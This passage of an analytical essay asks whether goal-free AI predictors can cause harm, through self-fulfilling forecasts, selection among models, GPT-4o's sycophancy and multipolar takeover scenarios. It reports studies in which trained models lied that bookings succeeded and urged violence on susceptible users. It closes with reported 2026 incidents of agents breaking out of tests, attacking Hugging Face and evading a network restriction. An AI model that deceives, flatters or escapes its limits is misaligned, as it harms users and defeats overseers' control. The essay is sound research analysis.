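Reinforcement learning creates an incentive to steer only when the model's forecasts affect the outcomes it is trained on. If a company trains a model by trial and error on questions about last year's elections, the results are already fixed, so the model is back in the first case. Trainers can also introduce the incentive without noticing, by comparing several finished predictors and keeping the one with the best record.

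A predictor that has learned in the third way favours answers because they make the world more predictable. It has a goal under the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, so any harm it caused would not refute reading A, the claim that a single AI system needs goals to be dangerous in this way. But the trainers would have produced that goal without anyone intending it, by rewarding only accuracy.

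Hudson repeats a warning that such a goal could be catastrophic in the worst case, because dead people are more predictable than living ones. The scoring rule does give a predictor that incentive, but to act on it, the predictor would have to find a forecast that led people to bring about such an outcome. The toy experiments give no reason to think this is easy.

### Must a predictor know about itself?

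The AI safety researcher Abram Demski explored these problems in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A start-up is building a machine that will answer any question about the future. An intern objects that people will act on the answers, so whenever several answers could come true, the machine will be choosing people's future for them. The staff then argue about whether a system that only minimizes its prediction error would make such choices.

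John Maxwell argued in reply that rewarding accuracy would not, by default, teach a predictor to steer, and he offered a $100 prize for a good account of what could go wrong. A predictor looking for a self-fulfilling answer has to take account of the answer it is about to give, but that answer isn't available until the predictor has finished computing it. Its model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts people follow, without identifying that machine as the predictor itself, just as someone can have a brain without being an expert on neurons. Maxwell called such a predictor "dualist", after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world.

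One critic answered that training favours simple models, so a predictor that has to describe a machine just like itself could save space by using the same internal machinery to make its own predictions and to describe that machine. Maxwell accepted that this might make the machine unusually easy to forecast, but denied that it would lead the predictor to recognize the machine as itself. Neither had an experiment to settle the matter.

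Another critic argued that when forecasts affect the outcomes used in training, as can happen with data from deployment, a model that happens to find fixed points will make smaller errors than one that doesn't, so training will keep it. The critic agreed that this probably wouldn't happen to a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, such as old records, and then left unchanged.

Demski replied that nothing has to search for fixed points. Suppose someone often asks the machine what he will do next, and tends to do whatever it predicts. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. Demski argued that the machine and the person together carry out an optimization that neither carries out alone. If the machine can predict where this process will end, it may give that end state as its prediction straight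 away.

One unusual objection involves a predictor with only a crude idea of itself. Suppose it believes that the box on the desk always gives whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. When the answer to a question depends on what the box will say, the predictor uses this belief to work out the box's answer, then gives that answer. Because the predictor is the box, the belief comes true. Checking its accuracy would not expose the problem, because its forecasts are correct. The objection does not explain why a predictor would acquire such a belief, but it shows that rewarding accuracy alone would not correct it.

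Maxwell later agreed that a predictor can reach self-fulfilling answers without knowing about itself. His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes several ways this could happen. In the simplest, operators keep asking the same question and the predictor takes account of how people reacted to its last answer, so its answers may change until they settle at a fixed point. The same thing happens when engineers retrain a model, but repeated use doesn't require retraining. Two predictors that each receive the other's forecasts could also reach self-fulfilling answers together, even if neither has any information about itself.

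A less obvious way involves a second predictor with an excellent record. Suppose the first predictor has to forecast the decision of a minister who is about to consult the second. The first works by drafting a story about the future and revising whatever looks implausible. It would be implausible for the second predictor to be wrong, so if that happens in a draft, the first changes the second's forecast. But the new forecast leads the minister to a different decision, which may call for another revision. The revisions stop at a fixed point, where the forecast comes true within the story. In a discussion of the article, Maxwell conceded that the search might not always find a fixed point, though one would be among the most plausible stories available.

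Maxwell had shown that low prediction error does not by itself require a predictor to recognize its own answers or look for self-fulfilling ones. His critics, and then Maxwell himself, showed that a lack of self-knowledge does not prevent a predictor from reaching a fixed point. Most of these arguments explain only how a predictor would reach some fixed point, not why it would prefer a world full of bank runs to a calm one. To have that preference, it would need training that rewards the effects of its forecasts, or an initial belief like the one about paperclips.

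## What happens when the most successful of many predictors are kept?

Most people who buy a predictor know little about how its makers trained it. They look at its record and keep it if it has been right more often than its rivals. This can reward a forecast for its effects even if the training didn't.

### Ten thousand towns

Suppose a company supplies forecasts of bank runs to 10,000 towns with one bank each. Depositors respond as in the earlier bank example, where 0.10 and 0.99 are both fixed points. The company has two versions of its predictor with the same code, which publishes the frequency of runs in its records. One version started with records from quiet years and the other with records from a panic. The low version publishes 0.10 in 9,900 towns, and the high version publishes 0.99 in the other 100. Both are accurate in the towns that use them.

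After each round, the company works out each version's average Brier loss in the towns that use it. It then reassigns the towns, multiplying each version's share by e^(−loss) and scaling the shares to add up to one. The losses are 0.09 for the low version and 0.0099 for the high one, so the odds of finding the high version in a town change each round by a factor of

e^(0.09 − 0.0099) = e^0.0801 ≈ 1.083.

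This is the replicator equation again, with accuracy in place of offspring. The odds grow by about 8.3 per cent a round, so going from 1 per cent of towns to 99 per cent takes ln 9,801 / 0.0801, or about 115 rounds.

| Round | Towns using the high version | Towns with a bank run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 25 | 7% | 16% |
| 50 | 36% | 42% |
| 75 | 80% | 82% |
| 100 | 97% | 96% |
| 115 | 99% | 98% |

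The product keeps improving by the company's own measure, with the average loss across all towns falling from 0.089 to 0.011. Nobody at the company wants a bank to fail, and neither version prefers runs, since the same code would publish 0.10 instead of 0.99 if its records were different. Retraining alone would have left both versions unchanged, because each is already at a fixed point. The runs spread only because the company compares the two versions.

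### Changing the rule

If the company reassigned towns at random, the high version's share would on average stay at 1 per cent. Eventually only one version would remain in use by luck, and the probability that it was the high one would equal its starting share, 1 in 100.

The company could instead score each version only on unpublished forecasts for some extra towns. About 10 per cent of those towns have runs, for other reasons, whichever version makes the forecast. The low version's loss is still 0.09, but the high version's is 0.89² + 0.09, or about 0.88. The high version's odds now fall by 55 per cent a round, and after six rounds it has gone from 100 towns to less than one.

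Hidden forecasts work because they test both versions on the same kind of town. The original rule tests each version on evidence that the version has helped to produce, whereas a statistician using Bayes' theorem would test all her hypotheses on the same evidence. The rule is easy to mistake for ordinary learning from evidence because, with the logarithmic score, e^(−loss) is the probability that a version gave to what actually happened, which is the factor by which she would adjust her confidence in a hypothesis. The high version does even better with this score. Its odds grow by about 31 per cent a round, and it needs only about 34 rounds.

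In the outbreak example, though, scoring hidden forecasts would favour a forecast of 0.8, which becomes wrong as soon as the health office publishes it, over the self-consistent forecast of 0.5. If the company scored only the error, as Boeken and colleagues propose, luck would determine which of the two versions it kept.

Towns may object to the runs themselves. If a run made a town about 9 per cent less likely to renew its contract, the high version would lose its advantage, and a larger drop in renewals would eliminate that version. The towns would then be selecting forecasts by their effects. LawZero's consequence invariance rules this out in training, but here such selection would protect the depositors.

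### Selection among programs that learn

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tried this kind of selection on programs that were still learning. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a program causes in its own incoming data. The incentive to cause it is hidden if the change would improve the program's score but the program learns as though it would not.

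The researchers used population-based training, a method for tuning learning programs. Engineers train many copies in parallel, and at regular intervals they replace the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly vary settings such as the speed of learning. This is much harsher than the exponential rule. If the company used this method and ranked its towns' predictors by average loss, the high version's share would rise from 1 to 100 per cent in nine rounds, passing through 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 52, 72 and 92 per cent.

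In the researchers' first test, a program guesses two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the first number in the next. Programs that learned by gradient descent alone guessed close to zero, as the researchers intended. When the researchers added selection to a large population, the programs often guessed above 0.5 for the second number.

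The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learning rule to count only the current round, so a program should always defect, and without selection the programs almost always did. With selection in large populations, they often cooperated, which means that programs built to ignore the future were giving up reward now for more later.

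This happens partly because selection depends on results over a longer period than the learning rule does. A program that sacrificed something earlier may be doing well by the time the programs are compared. Yet cooperation appeared even when the researchers compared the programs after every round. They suggest that a program cooperating now was probably also cooperating just before, so cooperation tends to coincide with high reward. Learning without selection can also bring out a hidden incentive. Q-learning, a simple method that involves no selection, failed the same test in 10 of 30 runs, apparently for this second reason, though only from a specially arranged starting point.

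The third experiment most closely resembles the towns. A small neural network learns to predict which of ten kinds of article a visitor to a news site will click, and the site uses these predictions to pick its top article. In the simulation, seeing an article increases a visitor's interest in others like it, and visitors who like the top article come back more often. The network's training rewards only correct predictions of clicks.

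When the researchers selected among twenty such networks by accuracy, the networks became accurate sooner. The users' interests changed faster and further, and so did the mix of users change faster. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, networks under selection caused larger changes than networks without it only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that level, they caused smaller changes. There may be few useful differences to select among until the networks predict fairly well.

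Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with context swapping, which rotates the programs through separate copies of the environment. A program that makes its surroundings easier to predict then leaves the benefit to the next program. In the first two tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level seen without selection, although in one setting with only ten programs, they still cooperated up to a fifth of the time. Context swapping failed on the news site. The researchers think it doesn't suit that environment because the copies become different over time, and the best predictions for one site's users may be wrong for another's. It would also fail in the towns, because a forecast of 0.99 causes a run in the same round, so the high version would score well in whichever town it was placed.

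The researchers built the influence on users into the news site, and they call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality", so we can't learn from it whether real recommendation systems change people's interests. But it does show that selection can strengthen such an influence without any change to the score each program learns from.

### From accuracy to approval

A later paper, *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025), models the same loop from the users' side. Users stay with a system if it predicts well for them, so the quality of its predictions selects among groups of users. The news site's audience narrowed through this kind of selection. In the model, learning tends to reinforce the survival of the fittest groups when data and computing power are unlimited, but several groups can coexist under more realistic limits.

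Experiments with language models have mostly rewarded approval rather than accuracy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After a few rounds, a booking assistant told users that their bookings had gone through when its booking tool had failed. A therapy chatbot encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if they seemed likely to rate that advice well. When only 2 per cent of users were open to such advice, the model learned to identify them from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else properly.

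Two precautions helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the behaviour, although it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in some cases subtler manipulation replaced them. Something similar happened when Ofria deleted the digital organisms that his test could catch. However, the users in the training experiment were language models that the researchers had told to reward bad advice, so we can't use its results to estimate how many real users would do so.

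### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which real users rewarded flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

User feedback entered the process at two points. During training, engineers had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. After training, the company gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released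 the model on the basis of the users' response.

By that Sunday the problem was clear to OpenAI, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The pressure towards flattery seems to predate this update. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, describes daily and weekly return rates as the key measures of success for ChatGPT. It also says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already getting emails in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had. The rollback therefore removed one bad update but did not necessarily change what the company was selecting for.

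### A model that people fought to keep

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from that month. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other tasks.

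OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users were choosing it each day by then, and feedback from its supporters had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users began building substitutes, and TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* describes a campaign to restore the model that continued after its removal.

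*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. At least one OpenAI employee hoped that one such model, GPT-4o, would die soon. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes his post from November 2025, in which he also called it "an insufficiently aligned model".

This is as close as any of these cases comes to a system that resists being switched off, but the resistance came from GPT-4o's users, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the model itself was trying to stay in service. A company that keeps the models its customers would miss will tend, over the years, to end up with models that people become attached to. The protest delayed GPT-4o's final removal by about six months, and later models kept some of the qualities that people liked.

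Many of the protesters had built working habits around GPT-4o or resented losing a choice they had paid for, so flattery doesn't explain all of the protest. Lai's sample includes only people who posted under the hashtag, so it can't show how typical they were.

### What competition does to honesty

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried to measure how competing for an audience affects a model's honesty. They had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, twenty simulated readers chose between them, and further training made the model more likely to write like the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false claims and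 other problems.

According to the paper's summary, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 per cent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The 6.3 and 14.0 per cent figures come from different training methods. The method that gave Llama its 6.3-point gain raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The summary's election figures similarly combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation.

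The relative increases also look large partly because some of the problems were rare to begin with. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
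| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Llama's 14.0 per cent increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 products in the test. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation was much larger, at about 32 more posts in 1,024, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Qwen also made more false claims in its sales pitches, although its sales hardly improved, so it is not clear that customers' choices caused the increase.

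El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18.0 per cent, and populism by 19.3 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This supports the simulated sales gain but is not evidence about the rates of deception. Overall, the experiment gives moderate evidence that competing for approval can make a model less honest, and weak evidence about how much.

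### Would predictors without goals go the same way?

All these language models learned from approval, so they are not goal-free. Any harm they do is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that AI needs goals to be dangerous.

But OpenAI also compared a finished version with its predecessor and relied on users' reactions. A company could do the same with predictors trained only to match old records. The effect would depend on how much forecasts can vary before customers reject them as inaccurate. If there is one correct answer and it soon comes out, as with tomorrow's weather, a version that tells people what they want to hear will lose customers to an accurate one. Forecasts can vary more when the answer comes out late or never, or when a forecast has several fixed points. Customers could then keep the version whose forecasts they like most, and their choices would steer the outcome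 even though none of the versions did.

This might take a long time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that rate the 115 rounds in the towns would take 23 years. Engineers who compare many candidates before each release would reach the same result much sooner, as long as the candidates' forecasts already affected the outcomes used to compare them.

### How the towns fare on the three tests

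Bank runs are very unlikely to spread by chance, since the high version would take over only once in a hundred tries under random reassignment.

Selection leads to panic from more starting points than a single agency did. With one agency, about 54 per cent of first forecasts led to panic, but with selection almost any mix of the two versions does. If only one town out of 10,000 started with the high version, that version would probably die out by chance, with a probability of about five in six. If a hundred towns started with it, it would almost certainly survive. Whether selection spreads panic or calm still depends on the depositors. If the fixed points had been 0.01 and 0.90, it would have spread calm just as quickly.

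The process can also get past some obstacles. If a regulator banned forecasts above 0.90, the high version would disappear, but a new version that published 0.90 would still frighten depositors into runs in 99 per cent of its towns. Its forecasts would be slightly wrong, with a loss of 0.018, still much better than 0.09. Once such a version appeared, perhaps because a programmer had capped the old one, its odds would grow by 7.5 per cent a round instead of 8.3. The regulator would have to lower the limit to about 0.70 to remove the advantage. A deposit guarantee would work better because it would make the high forecasts wrong.

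The towns are a counterexample to reading C, the claim that nothing steers towards harm without a goal. They also count against reading B, because all their AI systems are goal-free and nobody wants the bank runs. They don't refute reading A, because a single predictor left alone would stay at its fixed point, and the steering takes a whole population. The case against reading B is weakest where it assumes that people don't react. Two banks in five are failing by round 50, and in a real country somebody would surely ask why long before round 115. Once people knew the reason, nothing in the model would stop them from withdrawing the high version, unless that version had customers who wanted to keep it, as GPT-4o did.

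## Could competition among AI systems without goals end in catastrophe?

A town can withdraw a predictor that causes bank runs if it is willing to go without forecasts for a while. A company may find this harder, because its rivals can keep using the predictor and take its customers. Some researchers think such competitive pressure could lead to disaster for a whole economy, even if no person or machine wanted it.

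AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the idea its best-known form in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one friend away from the restaurant.

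The walkers all want dinner, so we would expect them to get there. Critch worries about groups in which no member wants to end up where the group is heading, but each keeps going because anyone who stops alone is left behind.

### The production web

Critch's main story begins with companies selling "management assistant" software, which analyzes a firm's finances and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

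One firm develops a version of the management assistant software that can write programs, including its own upgrades. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of the firms involved, and the workers leave with generous payments. The most automated firms make deals faster than the others and increasingly trade among themselves. Eventually mining, construction and manufacturing companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

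Each company now more or less maximizes production in its industry. Its exact objectives are hidden in a large network of numbers that developers once tuned to give good business results. Goods become very cheap. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Even the boards of directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts are little help, because they judge competition cases by whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well.

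By the time everyone agrees the companies are dangerous, people depend on them for basic needs and the factories are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't, until humanity dies out.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the rest either follow or lose importance. Critch attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure to produce, which he compares to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat does. A slow firm shrinks no matter who runs it. On this view, fixing or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough, and people would also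 have to reduce the pressure.

Critch wrote every version himself, so their common ending illustrates his idea but is not evidence for it.

### Would an aligned company abandon its owners?

In the discussion of the post, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why a company's AI would maximize production if it did what shareholders wanted. Competition explains why firms produce and invest a great deal, but it doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. If shareholders were running out of drinking water, an aligned AI executive would work on finding more, and it would have warned the board long before then. Christiano concluded that the story depends on an ordinary alignment failure, in which AI systems don't do what their owners want.

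Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. Suppose most investors save 99 per cent of their income and one saves 95 per cent, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the share falls by only about 31 per cent, because the investor's wealth grows about 6,900-fold (10,000 to the power of 0.95/0.99) while the others' grows 10,000-fold.

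Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an AI chief executive that regularly consults its board. The consultations slow the company down, so the board tells it to consult less, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down together, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch also warned against treating almost perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. (That calculation is alarming only if a single mistake is fatal. Small mistakes in different directions could largely cancel out.)

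Christiano was not persuaded, because an executive that keeps its board content with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants is exactly what he means by a misaligned system. Another participant pointed out that the United States, its allies and China account for a large share of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. If AI advisers honestly told these governments that everyone was about to die, the governments would have the means and the motive to intervene. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a race this century in which rival cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out, and about a 3 per cent chance of a takeover by a single power.

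Christiano seems right about the last stage of the catastrophe, which requires somebody to keep choosing factories over drinking water. Critch has the better argument about the early stage, when companies give up oversight one step at a time because each step brings an immediate benefit. But both were discussing AI systems with objectives, so neither argument settles what would happen with systems that have none.

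### Does selection favour selfish AI?

In the production web, competition selects among companies. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that it will also select among AI systems, because they meet the same three conditions as the rabbits. AI systems vary, because companies adapt them to different tasks. New systems resemble old ones, because developers reuse designs and data that worked. Some systems spread faster than others, because customers prefer them or rivals copy them. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to.

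In one of his examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it.

That agent has a goal, but another of Hendrycks's examples also applies to systems without goals. Suppose a company uses two AI systems. It can easily switch off one, but the other is so closely tied into daily work that removing it would cause serious trouble. The company is more likely to keep the second, even if both are pure predictors.

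In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. His three conditions cover any selection, including dog breeding, but his conclusion about selfishness holds only for blind selection. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and in many breeds they have produced meek, obedient animals. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. People decide which AI systems to develop and release, so AI is domesticated in the same sense as dogs.

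Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domesticated AI is safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal. They also agree that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human control and competing for resources.

Their distinction is useful, but controlling reproduction does not guarantee that breeders get what they want. OpenAI decided which version of GPT-4o to release, and it released one that flattered users. Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can have results no company intended, but they deny that it must favour selfish systems, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear power. Airlines lose passengers when their planes crash, but flattery is harder to select against because the people it harms may like it.

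*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. AI systems in an ecosystem could evolve much faster than animals, because they could inherit what earlier systems had learned and improve themselves by design. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete and centralized human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their view that becoming complex enough to evolve further may be a more important milestone for AI than human-level intelligence.

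The two sides disagree more about how near the danger is than about policy. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents but regards today's systems as fully domesticated. He adds that a language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI used customers' reactions to decide which model to keep, and customers can react well to false statements. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying protection against serious harm. Boudry objects that delaying a useful technology can also do serious harm, as he thinks happened with nuclear energy.

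Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they have a repeatable way to measure how close a particular deployment is to evolving by itself. Goal-free predictors would be at the safe end of any such scale, because a system that only answers questions can spread only if people or other software copy it.

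### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without anyone seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because voters and consumers put pressure on them. These institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep meeting people's basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

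In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work, most of that income stops reaching workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which weakens the rules that might have slowed them. People also stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, so companies need AI even more.

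In the milder outcome, people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the worse one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose the price of these necessities rises by 7 per cent a year and a household's income by 2 per cent. After 29 years, the necessities cost four times as much relative to its income, even though the economy has grown throughout.

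Christiano's objection applies here too. Income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of AI companies, who are people, so human spending could stay high overall, though it might be very unequal. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners will also hand decisions to AI, because companies that insist on close human oversight will lose to companies that don't. They add that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

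*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticizes this account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organize, and Jedlička expects this resistance to slow, divert or reverse the process. He also thinks major social conflict is likely, and that fear of powerful AI might disrupt society before the AI does.

The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process, and answer that losing influence in one area weakens people's defences in the others. This explains how resistance might fail but doesn't show how likely that is. Jedlička uses history mainly to suggest possibilities, so he doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. One of the forces he lists, people's attachment to AI, can also work against resistance, as it did when users organized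 to keep GPT-4o in service.

### The production web with predictors only

Critch's companies have objectives, and most of the AI systems in the other two accounts also act for themselves. To see how much the risk of catastrophe depends on this, suppose that all the AI systems in the production web are predictors without goals. A manager describes a plan, the predictor returns the probability that the plan will raise next year's profit, and the manager decides. Suppose also that nobody uses a scaffold that picks the most profitable plan and carries it out, because the predictor and scaffold together would have a goal.

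| Step in the story | With predictors only |
|---|---|
| Companies that don't use the software fall behind | Survives |
| Managers hand over their decisions | Survives in part, if managers follow every forecast |
| Companies trade too fast for people to follow | Fails |
| The software upgrades itself | Fails, though engineers can use forecasts to choose upgrades |
| Software and robots replace the workers | Mostly fails |
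| Regulators lose track | Survives in part |
| People can no longer stop the companies | Mostly fails |
| The companies use up shared resources | Survives |

The steps that fail require something that acts without waiting for a person. A manager who spends five minutes on each forecast makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour day, so trade stays slow enough for other people to follow. People also still have to do the work that ordinary machinery can't, such as driving trucks and running mines. They can strike, refuse an order or tell a regulator what they have seen, and the state still needs their taxes. People therefore keep much of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

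However, regulators might struggle to find out why a company had closed a factory, because the manager might only be able to say that the forecast was good. Owners could also defend a profitable company in court and in politics, as they do now.

The last step still holds because it never required an AI with a goal. Suppose 100 companies draw water from the same underground source. A new pump earns its owner £50,000 a year, but it lowers the water level, which costs each of the 100 companies £2,000 a year. Each manager asks the predictor whether a pump would be profitable, and it correctly predicts that one would add £48,000 a year to the company's profit. If every company installs a pump, each earns £50,000 but loses £200,000, so each is £150,000 a year worse off. Yet any company that removed its own pump would lose another £48,000 a year.

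All the forecasts in this example are correct. The managers could also ask what would happen if everyone installed a pump, and the predictor would forecast the £150,000 loss. They would still need an agreement to avoid it, and forecasts could affect whether they got one. If managers keep to a deal only when they expect the others to, then a forecast that the deal will hold could come true, but so could a forecast that it will collapse, depending on which one they are given.

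The falling water level meets the tests for goal-like danger fairly well. It is no accident, it doesn't depend on which company installs the first pump, and it continues despite appeals for restraint. But a meter and an enforced limit would stop it, and no predictor would look for a way around them. The example is only limited evidence against reading B, the claim that a world of goal-free AI is free of this kind of danger, because people overused shared resources long before computers, and predictors would mainly help them find more profitable ways to do it.

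Another of Critch's stories could end in catastrophe much faster. Two hostile countries each use AI to watch for an attack. In one version, officers read the system's output and have orders to retaliate with everything they have. A system malfunctions, the officers believe the false alarm, and the war kills everyone. The warning system can be a pure predictor, since it only has to report that an attack is under way. If the chance of such a false alarm is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in fifty years is about 40 per cent.

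AI systems without goals could therefore contribute to the worst catastrophe imaginable. In the terms used here, though, such a war would be a terrible accident rather than a goal-like danger. One officer who doubted the alarm could prevent it, and nothing in the warning system would then work toward starting one. The countries' threats increase the harm a false alarm can do, but not the chance of one.

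### Would the predictors stay predictors?

The limits that keep the predictor economy safer also make it slower. A program that needs one second per decision can make 86,400 a day, 900 times as many as the manager. A company could gain this speed by adding a few lines of scaffold code that carry out the best-looking plan automatically.

The writer Gwern Branwen made the general argument in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He calls a system that only informs people a tool, and one that acts on its own an agent. He argues that agents are worth more to their owners because nobody has to approve each action. He also argues that agents will be better at learning and reasoning, because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem. If he is right, a company that sells only tools would have less valuable and less capable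 products than competitors that sell agents.

Branwen's first point is hard to dispute where speed matters, as in financial trading. It is weaker in a field like medicine, where a doctor has to approve the treatment and mistakes can do serious harm. If he is right, a world with only goal-free AI would not last without enforcement, because competition would lead companies to replace predictors with agents. A catastrophe could then come from those agents, which would fit the claim that dangerous AI needs goals.

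Events in 2026 give some evidence of how strong this pressure is. In February, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Critch's theory would predict this, since Anthropic was unwilling to stop while others continued developing AI.

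But AI companies did stop some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and all use of them with tools, which temporarily removed much of what made them agents. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

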